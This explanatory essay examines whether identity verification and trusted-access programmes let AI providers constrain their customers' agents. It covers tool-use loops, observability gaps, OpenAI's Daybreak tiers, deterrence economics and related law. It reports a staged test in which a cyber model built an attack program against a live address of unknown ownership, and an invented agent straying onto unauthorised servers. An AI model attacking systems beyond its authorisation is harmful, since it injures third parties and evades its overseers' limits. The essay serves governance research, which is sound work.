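# Whether knowing the customer constrains what the customer's AI agents do

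## The customer, the scaffold and the agent

Most people who use the strongest AI language models reach them over the internet, through an account, while the models stay on computers that the company selling them runs or rents. That company is the provider, and the person or organisation that holds the account is the customer. Providers increasingly want to know who the customers of their most capable models are. PYMNTS reported in *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) that in June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing to ask some users for proof of identity, possibly a government-issued document and in some cases a selfie. Checking that a customer is a particular real person or organisation is called identity verification. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs a programme called Daybreak, under which models refuse fewer cybersecurity requests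 from organisations that have applied and qualified. A programme that loosens a model's restrictions for approved customers is a form of trusted access.

Besides chatting with models, customers write software that uses them to send emails, edit files or probe servers, sometimes for hours with nobody present. The provider knows the customer but sees little of that software. People disagree about whether knowing the customer makes up for not seeing the software, and the disagreement depends on some details of how these systems work.

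### A model and the software around it

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To do anything else it needs a scaffold, the customer's software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and carries out its outputs. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), who studied how governments and companies could track AI agents, use the word more broadly, for any method of structuring calls to a model that helps it pursue goals, including extra prompts, memory and planning routines as well as tools. They do not count a bare model as an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) likewise reserves the term "agent" for an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. An agent is therefore a model and its scaffold working together.

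One model can therefore be part of very different agents. Chan and colleagues point out that two instances of the same system can behave differently because they have different tools and instructions. The tests a developer runs before release do not account for what users later connect to the model.

The literature has no settled names for the parties. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, distinguish the model developer, the system deployer (who builds and operates the larger system around the model) and the user. Under these definitions, a firm that writes its own scaffold is a deployer. Chan and colleagues use "deployer" for whoever serves a model or an agent to others, so the same firm, calling a hosted model from its own scaffold, is a "user". Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, use "vendor"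 and "operator", which closely match "provider" and "customer". The advantage of "provider" and "customer" is that they identify the parties by their relation to the account, which is what an identity check attaches to.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a security firm with a dozen staff tests its clients' websites for weaknesses. The provider has checked the firm's company registration and the passport of its technical director, who signed the application. Each client has signed a letter listing the web addresses that the firm may attack. At eleven every night, a program on the firm's own server starts testing these addresses using the provider's model. Nobody watches it run, and the director reads the findings at eight the next morning.

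The firm is fictitious, but OpenAI does offer this kind of access through a tier called Daybreak Red, which is for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before attackers do) and similar work. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to systems that the customer owns, operates or has explicit authorisation to test, and tells customers not to enable it for customer-facing applications or third-party access. For firms that want to pass the capability on, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a separate partner programme in which approved companies can bring the models into security products and managed services.

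Suppose the invented firm has approval of that second sort, and its clients can log in to a dashboard and ask in plain words for another test of a page. A client's employee who types such a request is a downstream user, someone who reaches the model through the customer's product without an account of her own. The provider has never checked her identity. Suppose also that one client's online shop sends its shoppers to a payment company, which has not signed a letter. If the agent follows the link and probes the payment company's servers, that company becomes an affected third party.

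### One run, step by step

Before the first night, the firm's engineers wrote a standing instruction for the model, the loop that keeps the agent going, and three tools: one to fetch a web page, one to scan a server for known weaknesses and one to save a finding.

At eleven the scaffold makes the first model call, which is one request to the provider's model and the answer to it. The request contains the standing instruction, the night's task and, for each tool, a name, a short description and the format its inputs must take. Trusted access also applies at this point. OpenAI requires a request for reduced cyber refusals from one of its models, GPT-6.1 Terra, to come from an approved organisation and an enabled project and to switch the cyber programme on explicitly. These conditions describe the customer's standing, not the code that sent the request.

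The model answers with a short structured request that names a tool and its input, such as the page-fetching tool and the address of a client's login page. Nothing has happened on the internet yet. Anthropic's developer guide, *How tool use works*, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The provider has most of its direct control at this step, because it trained the model and can put filters around it. The model can also refuse, which ends the loop.

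Next the scaffold runs the tool. It takes the name and the address from the model's answer and runs the firm's code on the firm's server. This is the first point at which the agent acts on the outside world, and the firm decides how it does so. The firm's code might compare the address with the client's letter and block the request, or hold it until a person approves it. The code might also do more than the tool's description suggests, such as fetching a page five hundred times when the model's answer called for it once. Anthropic never receives the code behind a customer's tool, only the description the customer wrote and the result the customer sends back.

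The result goes back in the next model call, along with the original messages and the model's request. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for its models, leaves the format of a tool's result up to the customer. The provider thus learns about the outside world only from the scaffold's report. In the standard loop, each call repeats the conversation so far, so a call late in the night contains a long transcript. A customer can change that, for instance by summarising the history or dividing the work among several agents that each see a part.

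The model may then name another tool, and the scaffold goes round again until the model gives a final answer or the scaffold stops calling. All the model calls that belong to one run make up a session. The firm knows which calls those are, since it made them; the provider may not, and Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had no reliable way to group the separate requests of its API customers into sessions. (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.)

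| Step | Who controls it | What the provider can observe | What the customer can observe | What the downstream user can observe | What an affected third party can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scaffold sends a model call | Customer | The text of the call and the account behind it | Everything | Her own request, if she started the run | Nothing |
| The model names a tool | Provider, through training and filters; customer, through its instructions | The text of the answer | The text of the answer | Whatever the dashboard shows | Nothing |
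| The scaffold runs the tool | Customer | Nothing | Everything it logs | Whatever the dashboard shows | Traffic that reaches its own systems |
| The result goes back in the next call | Customer | The result as the scaffold reports it | The real result and the reported one | Whatever the dashboard shows | Nothing |
| The loop continues or stops | Customer; also the model, by finishing or refusing | Whether another call arrives | Everything | The finished findings | Whether the traffic goes on |

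The customer's column shows what the firm could see. At three in the morning its logs are complete, but nobody there is reading them. In the payment company's column, the staff may well be awake, but they would see requests from an unfamiliar server with nothing to identify the model or the account. Chocron and colleagues call this split an observability gap, in which one side sees the agent's acts and the other sees the model calls.

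In some arrangements, the provider carries out the third step. Anthropic runs certain tools itself, including web search, web page retrieval and a space for executing code, so it sees what they do. A single customer request can set off several searches on Anthropic's machines before an answer comes back. Providers also publish their own agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, a coding agent. Because the provider wrote the scaffold, it can follow a piece of work from start to finish. But the security firm's agent is the usual case, since the vast majority of tool use through Anthropic's interface involves tools that customers define and run. Even where Anthropic supplies the format for a tool, as it does for running shell commands or operating a browser, the customer's software runs the tool.

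### Two positions

One position holds that a named customer will keep the agent in bounds because the customer has something to lose. The firm's director knows that if her agent attacks a company outside the client list, the provider can close the account, the clients can leave and the police can investigate. She also has access to every line of her scaffold. On this view, she will have her engineers check each address, cap the rate of requests and end the run at five without anyone supervising her. Much of the appeal is that the provider can leave most of its customers' traffic unread, because the person with the information also has the motive to prevent an attack.

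OpenAI has made a version of this case for trusted access. According to the news site TechRound, the company says that risk depends on the user and their access as well as on the model, and it wants to rely on "verification, trust signals, and accountability". Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that somebody has an incentive to prevent it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes "identity binding", which would build the link between an agent and an accountable person or entity into the technology. For example, an agent's internet phone calls could carry a tag identifying whoever controls it, which would make scams easier to pursue. Identity binding could help even where that person is not fully responsible for the agent's actions, and it need not make their name public.

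*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) observes that almost all current systems for giving agents identities assume that accountability requires revealing who someone is, and it questions that assumption. This is more a disagreement within the first position about who must know the customer's name than an attack on that position, since a customer whose name only an authority could uncover would still have something to lose.

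The other position is that a provider can't learn what a customer's scaffold does from the account name. A second firm could have the same paperwork and approval as the first, but no address check in its scaffold. The provider's records for the two firms would look alike, and on most nights so would their model calls, because a check that runs inside the customer's code leaves no trace in a call unless the customer mentions it. Vetting a firm at sign-up also settles little about its later conduct, because the firm can rewrite its scaffold the next day.

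The scaffold also affects conduct. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold around a fixed model changes how far the model complies with banking conduct rules, and that the effect differs between models. Following banking rules is quite different from attacking websites overnight, but if the effect is at all general, a provider that knows its model and its customer still does not know a large part of what determines the agent's behaviour. Anthropic itself acknowledges that providers have "limited visibility into the architecture of their customers' agents". On this view, OpenAI can have a firm promise to follow Daybreak's rule about authorised targets but cannot easily check that it does, because the clients' letters are in the firm's files.

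The first position is about the customer's motives and the second is about the provider's information, so one can believe both that the provider sees almost nothing and that the director will behave. The positions conflict over whether the fear of consequences can restrain an agent that the provider cannot watch.

### Five premises

That fear is reasonable only if the harm leads to consequences for somebody who could have prevented it. The first position therefore depends on five premises, all of which must hold in the same case.

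1. Someone notices the harm. The payment company has to spot the probing in its records and recognise it as an attack.
2. Someone traces the harm to an account. The trail has to run from the address of a rented server to the right provider, and from there to one customer among many.
3. The account leads to the person in control. The verified name has to belong to whoever built the agent or set it going. The director's name does so when her own program starts the run at eleven; it is less clear that it does when a client's employee asks for a test through the dashboard.
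4. A sanction follows that this person minds. Losing the account, the clients or a court case has to be likely enough, and bad enough, to weigh on the director before the run begins.
5. This person can control the agent. Once the director has decided that the agent must stay off the payment company's servers, she has to be able to keep it off them, all night, with nobody at the screen.

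## What identity verification establishes about a customer

Identity verification gives the provider a name to start from when an agent does harm. People can easily read more into it, because calling users "trusted" tends to blur five separate questions: who the customer is, who controls the account now, which organisation the customer belongs to, what the customer is permitted to do, and what the customer will actually do.

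The five are easy to tell apart in the invented security firm. The provider learns who the director is from her passport. Each night, though, the firm's server identifies itself with an API key, a secret string sent with every model call, and a thief who copied the key could make calls that the provider would record under the firm's account. The company registration proves that the firm exists, but the director needs further evidence that she may sign for it. Each client's letter gives permission for one list of web addresses. No document covers what the agent will do tonight, and the director won't find out until eight in the morning.

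These facts also become outdated at different rates. A name normally stays accurate for decades, but a key can leak in an afternoon, and permission to test a website lapses when the client's contract ends.

### From one person's ID to a cybersecurity programme

In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves before they could use some of its models through its API. *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts*, from the trade news site IT Brew, reported that the applicant needed a government-issued ID and that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it added the requirement because a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users complained that the process sent them to an outside company, Persona, and that accounts in the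 lower usage tiers could not call o3 and o4-mini without verifying.

The name "organisation verification" overstated what OpenAI checked, which was one person's document. That person then stood for the whole organisation. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that the check did not extend to individual users, and that criminals could still get into a machine that was logging in and hijack its credential.

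OpenAI now checks the person and the business separately. Its current help page, *API Organization Verification*, describes the two checks, and products may require either or both. For the business check, the applicant gives the organisation's legal name and address and, on request, a registration or tax number and evidence that she may act for it. OpenAI may compare these with official records. For the identity check, she needs the physical identity document and possibly a selfie, and she can verify only one account or organisation. She may also have to describe what the organisation does or how it intends to use OpenAI's models, but OpenAI has no official register against which to check a stated intention.

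OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from somebody patching software or somebody planning a break-in, and that restrictions meant to stop attackers had also obstructed people fixing software. In February 2026 it started a pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, that used the customer's identity to help judge requests whose wording was ambiguous. Individuals could pass an automated identity check and meet fewer refusals, and a limited set of organisations got more permissive models.

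By April OpenAI was opening the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios, in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), described a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not want to decide arbitrarily who gets access for legitimate work, so it preferred "clear, objective criteria" such as identity verification.

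Verifying a customer's identity does not tell the provider whether she may attack a particular server. Identity is still an appealing criterion, because a passport is either genuine or not and software can check a great many of them. OpenAI seems to accept this limitation. Its April announcement also called for clearer signals of intent and better visibility into use. In May, in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company wrote that wider access would require more confidence about three separate matters: who is using the model, what systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

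An example in the May announcement also shows how approval can stand in for evidence of permission. OpenAI asked its models for working code to exploit a publicly known flaw in some web software. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined. The version for approved defenders wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. OpenAI then asked for the exploit to be run against a live web address, without indicating who owned it. The approved-defender version declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, available only in a limited preview, built a program to attack the address and tested it on a local server. The only difference between the refusal and the attack program was the level of access. The example was staged with a placeholder address, so it is weak evidence about how OpenAI handles real traffic.

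### What Blue and Red loosen

In August 2026, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. Red also covers penetration testing and controlled research into new vulnerabilities.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the Blue tier removed the filters that screen cybersecurity requests to its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Red tier gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which the company had trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested the models internally on requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for its predecessor. The test measured how often a model responds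 to such requests, and OpenAI chose requests at the dangerous end, so it probably understates how much Blue helps with everyday defence. Even so, Red approval matters far more than Blue if the worry is an agent carrying out attacks.

The gap has widened with newer models. Under OpenAI's current rules, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, it does so only for users in an organisation that OpenAI has approved for Red. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol require Red, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval on top of Red. Two people with equally valid passports and the same Blue settings can therefore get different answers from GPT-6 Astra because of where they work. OpenAI has written that it wants to extend lower refusals on Astra to Blue, so this may change.

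### Vetting a person and vetting an organisation

An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device, Biometric Update reported in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members must protect their logins with a physical security key. Biometric Update distinguishes the identity check, which ties a real person to the account, from the key, which protects that account at later logins.

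OpenAI also treats identity verification and account security separately. It can suspend a member's access because her account security has lapsed, even though she remains identity-verified. The identity check itself can go wrong. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts after correcting a technical fault in its verification process, and told those users to apply again.

Organisations go through more steps, which OpenAI describes in *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. An administrator submits a form, and Persona then emails the organisation's contact to request a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate equivalent of an identity check. OpenAI then reviews the organisation's eligibility and suitability itself, and may ask about its cybersecurity capabilities and the defensive work it plans. OpenAI considers identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen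 cybersecurity more broadly. That last criterion requires a judgement about usefulness, which is slightly at odds with the stated preference for objective tests. OpenAI makes the decision, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

After OpenAI vets and approves an organisation, its administrators choose which users, groups or API projects can use the loosened model. In an API project the user may be a program, because any software that holds the project's key can make calls, subject to any technical conditions OpenAI attaches.

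OpenAI learns different things when it approves individuals and organisations. For an individual, it has a face, a document and a physical key, but it may know little about her employer or whose systems she works on. For an organisation, it knows the legal entity, its address and its line of business, but relies on the organisation to know its own staff. In August OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. It now accepts applications for Red only from businesses, although some individuals have access as an exception. OpenAI therefore gives its most permissive models to customers whose individual users it knows less well, presumably because it thinks it learns more from an organisation's internal controls and line of business than from a passport. That may be right, but the safeguard then depends partly on the organisation's own discipline.

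### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic also uses Persona to check individuals' IDs and to run a business check, in which organisations supply details such as their legal name. Anthropic has written that responsible handling of powerful technology "starts with knowing who is using it", and it uses the verification data only to confirm who people are. These checks do not establish what anyone is allowed to attack.

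A separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, addresses that question. Security professionals apply to it when Claude blocks their legitimate work. Anthropic leaves many tasks open to every user without it, including secure code review and looking for vulnerabilities in one's own source code, but malware analysis or testing whether an exploit works may trigger its filters. The programme used to have a single level of access and now has three tiers, beginning with Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Organisations that use Anthropic's API or its Enterprise plan can apply for any tier, while customers on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans qualify for one, called Defense Access. As at OpenAI, business accounts have the widest choice of access.

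Anthropic has also tied approval to its ability to review what a customer did. In April 2026 its application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention, meaning that the provider does not keep prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic let these organisations set up a separate workspace with retention switched on. This is one of the few conditions that concern what the customer does, and it works only after the customer has acted.

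### An order that turned on nationality

On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted access to two AI models by nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export control directive, received at 5:21 that afternoon, to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, giving only the need to ensure compliance as its reason. Bloomberg, in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

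To block only the people the order covered, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of everyone who could reach the models. Their location would not have been enough, because the order applied to foreign nationals living in the United States. Identity documents would have helped only in part. A passport states nationality, but a driver's licence generally does not, and a company's registration number does not show its engineers' citizenship. Anthropic would have been in breach if it had served a verified American business with one Canadian on its security team. It most likely shut down access for everyone because it had no record of nationality for most users and could not compile one in an evening.

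The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that developers and their customers now need to consider internal controls for establishing the nationality of AI users. The customers' role matters because an employer generally knows its staff's citizenship and the AI provider generally does not.

Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, although the letter gave no details. The company replied that the vulnerabilities found with this method were minor and that other public models could find them too. Whoever was right, nationality is a poor predictor of whether someone will try to bypass a safeguard. But export controls restrict who may receive a technology, regardless of what the recipient intends to do with it. Anthropic has since included a successor, Mythos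 5.1, in its Cyber Verification Program.

### The firm passes every check

Suppose the invented firm has submitted everything a provider could reasonably request of it, and every item is genuine.

| Fact | What the firm submits | What the provider can confirm | What rests on the firm's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | The director's passport and a selfie | The document is genuine and the face matches | Very little |
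| Who controls the account now | Secure logins for staff and a key for the server | The right credential arrived | Nobody has copied or lent the key |
| Which organisation the customer belongs to | A registration number and proof that the director may act for the firm | The firm exists in official records | Who works there this month |
| What the customer has permission to do | A description of its work and a promise to test only permitted systems | The firm made the promise | Which websites the clients' letters list |
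| What the customer will do | Its intended use | Some of what happened, afterwards, if it keeps and reads the calls | How the scaffold will behave tonight |

OpenAI's onboarding rules exclude "externally offered security services" from standard Daybreak access. Because the firm sells its testing to others, it would need the partner programme even if it had no client dashboard. The firm has a dozen staff, while the partners OpenAI names include much larger companies such as Accenture, IBM and KPMG. In that programme, the partner and its client define the boundaries of each job, and safeguards can include defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight, depending on the work. In August, OpenAI similarly advised Daybreak customers in general to specify which systems and actions are authorised and to enforce those limits with permission settings.

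The provider could ask to see the clients' letters. It would then have to establish that each signatory speaks for the client, that the client controls every address on the list, and that nothing has changed since. Part of this is feasible. Companies that issue security certificates for websites routinely make applicants prove control of an address by placing a code there, and a provider could do the same. The checks would burden every customer, and the lists would need constant upkeep.

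The firm's account of its work can turn out to be wrong even if the firm is honest. The director may have read every letter and described the work truthfully, and the agent may still stray from the online shop to the payment company's servers. The shop could not have given permission to test those servers, and the director never claimed that it had.

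## The argument that accountability deters misuse

Suppose instead that the director of the invented security firm is dishonest. She holds the same genuine passport and company registration, but plans to have the agent break into the payment company and sell the customer records it finds. The deterrence argument fits this case best, because she chooses the harm in advance and can weigh the possible consequences for herself. The fifth premise, that the person can control the agent, also matters less here than it does for unintended harm, because she wants the agent to attack.

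### The expected sanction

The standard analysis of such a choice comes from economics. In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) asked how much a society should spend on police and courts, and how heavily it should punish those it convicts. The spending affects the probability of discovering an offence and of catching and convicting the offender. An offender who reasons in the same way multiplies the probability of punishment by its size, and commits the offence if the gain is larger.

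For a customer of an AI provider, the probability of punishment breaks down into the first four premises:

Expected sanction = P(noticed) × P(traced to an account) × P(account leads to the person) × P(sanction follows) × loss

Each probability is conditional on the previous step having succeeded. P(traced to an account), for instance, is the chance of finding the account once somebody has noticed the break-in. The loss is whatever the sanction would take from the director, whether money or things she would pay to keep. Identity verification mainly raises P(account leads to the person).

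Suppose the payment company has a 20% chance of noticing the break-in, and investigators then have a 30% chance of tracing it to the firm's account. The account leads to the director 50% of the time, and she is sanctioned in 50% of those cases. The sanction would cost her $1,000,000. The table shows how the expected sanction changes when verification or tracing improves, and when she has less to lose.

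| Case | Noticed | Traced to an account | Account leads to the person | Sanction follows | Loss | Expected sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $1,000,000 | $15,000 |
| Verification | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.5 | $1,000,000 | $28,500 |
| Better tracing | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $1,000,000 | $45,000 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 | $1,000,000 | $85,500 |
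| Both, with assets of $400,000 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 | $400,000 | $34,200 |

If the stolen records would sell for $50,000, neither better verification nor better tracing deters her alone, but the two together do, as long as she has the full $1,000,000 to lose. Without better tracing, the expected sanction would be only $30,000 even if every account led with certainty to the right person. Perfect tracing without verification would bring it to exactly $50,000, which leaves her indifferent. Because the probabilities multiply, verification adds $13,500 to the expected sanction when tracing is poor and three times as much, $40,500, when investigators can usually tell which account was used.

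These inputs are illustrative, and the true values probably vary a great deal between kinds of misuse. For example, victims notice a flood of spam at once, but a theft of records can go unnoticed for months. The calculation also assumes that the offender is neutral about risk. In a later lecture, Becker pointed out that a state could spend less on catching criminals and keep the expected punishment the same by punishing more heavily. He added that people who like risk respond more to a higher probability of conviction than to a harsher penalty. A small chance of ruin would therefore deter them less than a near-certain fine with the same expected cost.

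The provider also influences the expected gain, since an agent that keeps meeting refusals is less likely to get the records. If the director had only a one in ten chance of success with an ordinary model, her expected gain would be $5,000, and even the starting sanction of $15,000 would deter her. Trusted access removes that protection. Judging by the gap between OpenAI's specialised cyber model and its general one, approval can change the expected gain far more than it changes the expected sanction. A provider that replaces refusals with accountability therefore needs the accountability to be strong.

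### When the offender cannot pay

The last row of the table illustrates what lawyers and economists call the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observed that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes her liable for $100,000 like one that makes her liable for $30,000, because she cannot pay more than she has. The director, who has $400,000, similarly ignores the $600,000 she could not pay. Verification and better tracing together would deter her from a $50,000 crime only if she had at least about $585,000.

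In Shavell's model of accidents, a person chooses how much to spend on care, x, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as she spends more. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h, where h is the harm an accident does. A risk-neutral person who must pay for any accident she causes, but whose assets y are smaller than h, minimises x + p(x)y instead, because she can lose no more than her assets. She therefore takes too little care, and if her assets are low enough she takes none. She may also take up an activity that she would avoid if she had to bear its full cost. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of a hundred million dollars that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

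The same limit applies to deliberate misuse, except that the firm gains from the crime rather than from saving money on care. This matters for AI agents because a very small firm can now do a lot of damage. The security firm's agent can reach companies that may be thousands of times larger than the firm. If the firm is a limited company, a civil judgment against it can normally be collected only from the company's own assets, although a court may hold the director personally liable for deliberate wrongdoing.

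A person without savings can still lose years in prison, but a prison sentence requires a prosecutor who takes the case and a country willing to act on it. If the director lives somewhere that rarely prosecutes attacks on foreign companies, and P(sanction follows) drops from 0.5 to 0.05, the expected sanction is only $8,550 even with both verification and better tracing.

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody catches, from the judgment-proof injurer, who cannot pay. Earlier writers had often conflated the two. Identity verification helps with the first problem but does not increase what a customer can pay.

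A provider could respond by admitting only customers with enough money or insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concluded that such requirements may improve decisions about whether to take a risk and how carefully, but may also keep out people with few assets who ought to be allowed in. The invented firm would likely be excluded. Compulsory insurance tends to strengthen the incentive to reduce risk when the insurer can observe how careful the policyholder is, and to weaken it otherwise. An insurer of the firm's agent would therefore want to see the scaffold, and it might have more success than the provider because it could make a code inspection a condition of the policy. Insurance would do little about a director who plans a crime, since liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing.

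### What providers can do to a customer

A refusal is the lightest response a provider has, and it denies the customer one answer. Anthropic (2026) lists warnings, suspension and termination of access as examples of its enforcement actions. A provider can also report a customer to the authorities or sue.

Reporting is already routine for one kind of content, child sexual abuse material. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material, up from 613 in the first half. Some of the rise may come from better detection rather than more abuse. The earlier report, Anthropic (2025), mentioned only matching uploads against known images, while the later one added classifiers that detect such material.

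Bans are far more common. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024, and the company has published two more half-yearly counts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |

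In the latest period, Anthropic banned nearly 8,000 accounts a day. About 3.6% of those bans led to an appeal, and about one appeal in thirty succeeded. The totals don't measure dangerous misuse, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules about which countries may use Claude.

The low number of appeals could mean that Anthropic seldom bans the wrong person. It could also mean that many of the people it bans don't care, because they can open another account the same day. These explanations have opposite implications for deterrence, and we can't distinguish them from the counts.

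Verification can increase what a customer loses when she is banned. A provider that notices misuse in its own traffic already knows the account, so it can ban it without tracing anything or knowing anybody's name. But the customer may lose very little if she can easily replace the account. If the provider notices one such customer in five and always bans her, and a replacement account costs her $500 in money and trouble, the expected sanction is $100. If she cannot get a replacement and her access was worth $100,000 to her, the expected sanction is $20,000. OpenAI's limit of one verification per person makes it harder to come back after a ban, though only for people who cannot borrow or buy a second identity.

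OpenAI attaches heavier consequences to trusted access. Its contract for Trusted Access for Cyber, Daybreak's forerunner, appears in English in *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian version of the application form. The customer promises that everything on the form is true and must tell OpenAI about material changes. The customer is responsible for all activity under its approved credentials, which include its API keys and the IDs of approved users, and may not share them with outsiders. It must notify OpenAI immediately if it reasonably suspects that someone has used them without authorisation. OpenAI may suspend or end the access without a refund, demand further documents or pursue any remedy the law allows.

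The contract also includes an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. If the payment company sued OpenAI over an attack that broke the programme's rules, the firm would have to pay OpenAI's damages and reasonable legal fees. The limits on the customer's liability in OpenAI's ordinary services agreement do not apply to these terms. Government bodies that cannot legally make such a promise are exempt from the indemnity.

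The indemnity clause sets no limit on what the director's company could owe, but in practice the company can lose no more than it owns, as in Shavell's example. The clause should matter a good deal to a bank or a large security company, which has the money to pay and lawyers who read contracts, and much less to a company with few assets. The indemnity also protects OpenAI, not the victim, who would still have to find the director's company and bring a claim under ordinary law.

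### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have studied for decades, mostly for street crime, whether offenders respond to threats as the formula implies. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Justice Department's research arm, the NIJ, of a 2013 essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". In a later review, *Deterrence*, Nagin argues more narrowly that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of whatever follows.

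Nagin bases his view of severity partly on natural experiments in which punishment increased sharply for one group. Project Exile in Richmond, Virginia, sent people with felony records who committed gun crimes to federal court, where sentences were much longer. Raphael and Ludwig compared adult with juvenile homicide arrests, and Richmond with similar cities, and found no apparent effect. Lee and McCrary found almost no drop in offending in Florida at age 18, when young people become subject to adult courts. Hjalmarsson found that young men's estimates of their chance of going to jail for car theft rose by only 5.2 percentage points at the age of majority, and that their self-reported offending did not clearly change.

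Two other studies did find an effect. Helland and Tabarrok compared Californians who had two convictions under the state's "three strikes" law with people who had been tried for a second such offence but convicted of a lesser one. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the group that faced 25 years or more for its next serious offence, but the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the benefit was worth. In a randomised trial, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski found that the imminent threat of even a short time in jail strongly motivated people to pay overdue court fines.

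Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence achieves little, while increases from a low level can matter. Some criminologists are less sure that severity matters so little, and attribute the weak results to the statistical models researchers use. Nagin's point about increases from a low level is more relevant to providers because most of their sanctions are mild, so making a ban harder to evade might have a noticeable effect.

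Nagin describes the certainty of punishment as the product of a series of conditional probabilities, as in the worked example, but he adds that equal increases in each need not deter equally. Someone who is arrested can lose her friends' respect and her standing at work even if she is never convicted. For the director, the worst part might be her clients finding out, well before any court is involved. If so, being identified through the account is itself a penalty, and verification deters more than the formula implies. This applies mainly to people with professional reputations, and not to a criminal whose associates would admire the break-in.

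### South Korea's real-name law

In July 2007 South Korea began requiring its largest websites to verify users' identities before they could post. The sites knew who their users were, but users could still post under nicknames. This is a fairly close parallel to a provider that keeps a customer's name in its files. According to *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012), the law had support from both main parties after several celebrities killed themselves, allegedly because of malicious comments. It covered 37 websites at first and 153 from 2009. Online libel carried up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won, about $20,000.

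Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, studied two political forums, one where members used nicknames and one, run by a newspaper, that already displayed real names. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the law took effect, and did the same for the summer of 2006 as a comparison. On the nickname forum, the share of posts with swear words fell from 5.16% to 3.71%, whereas a year earlier it had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%. If it would have risen similarly without the law, the law cut that share by more than a third. On the real-name forum, the share hardly changed, from 4.66% to 4.71%.

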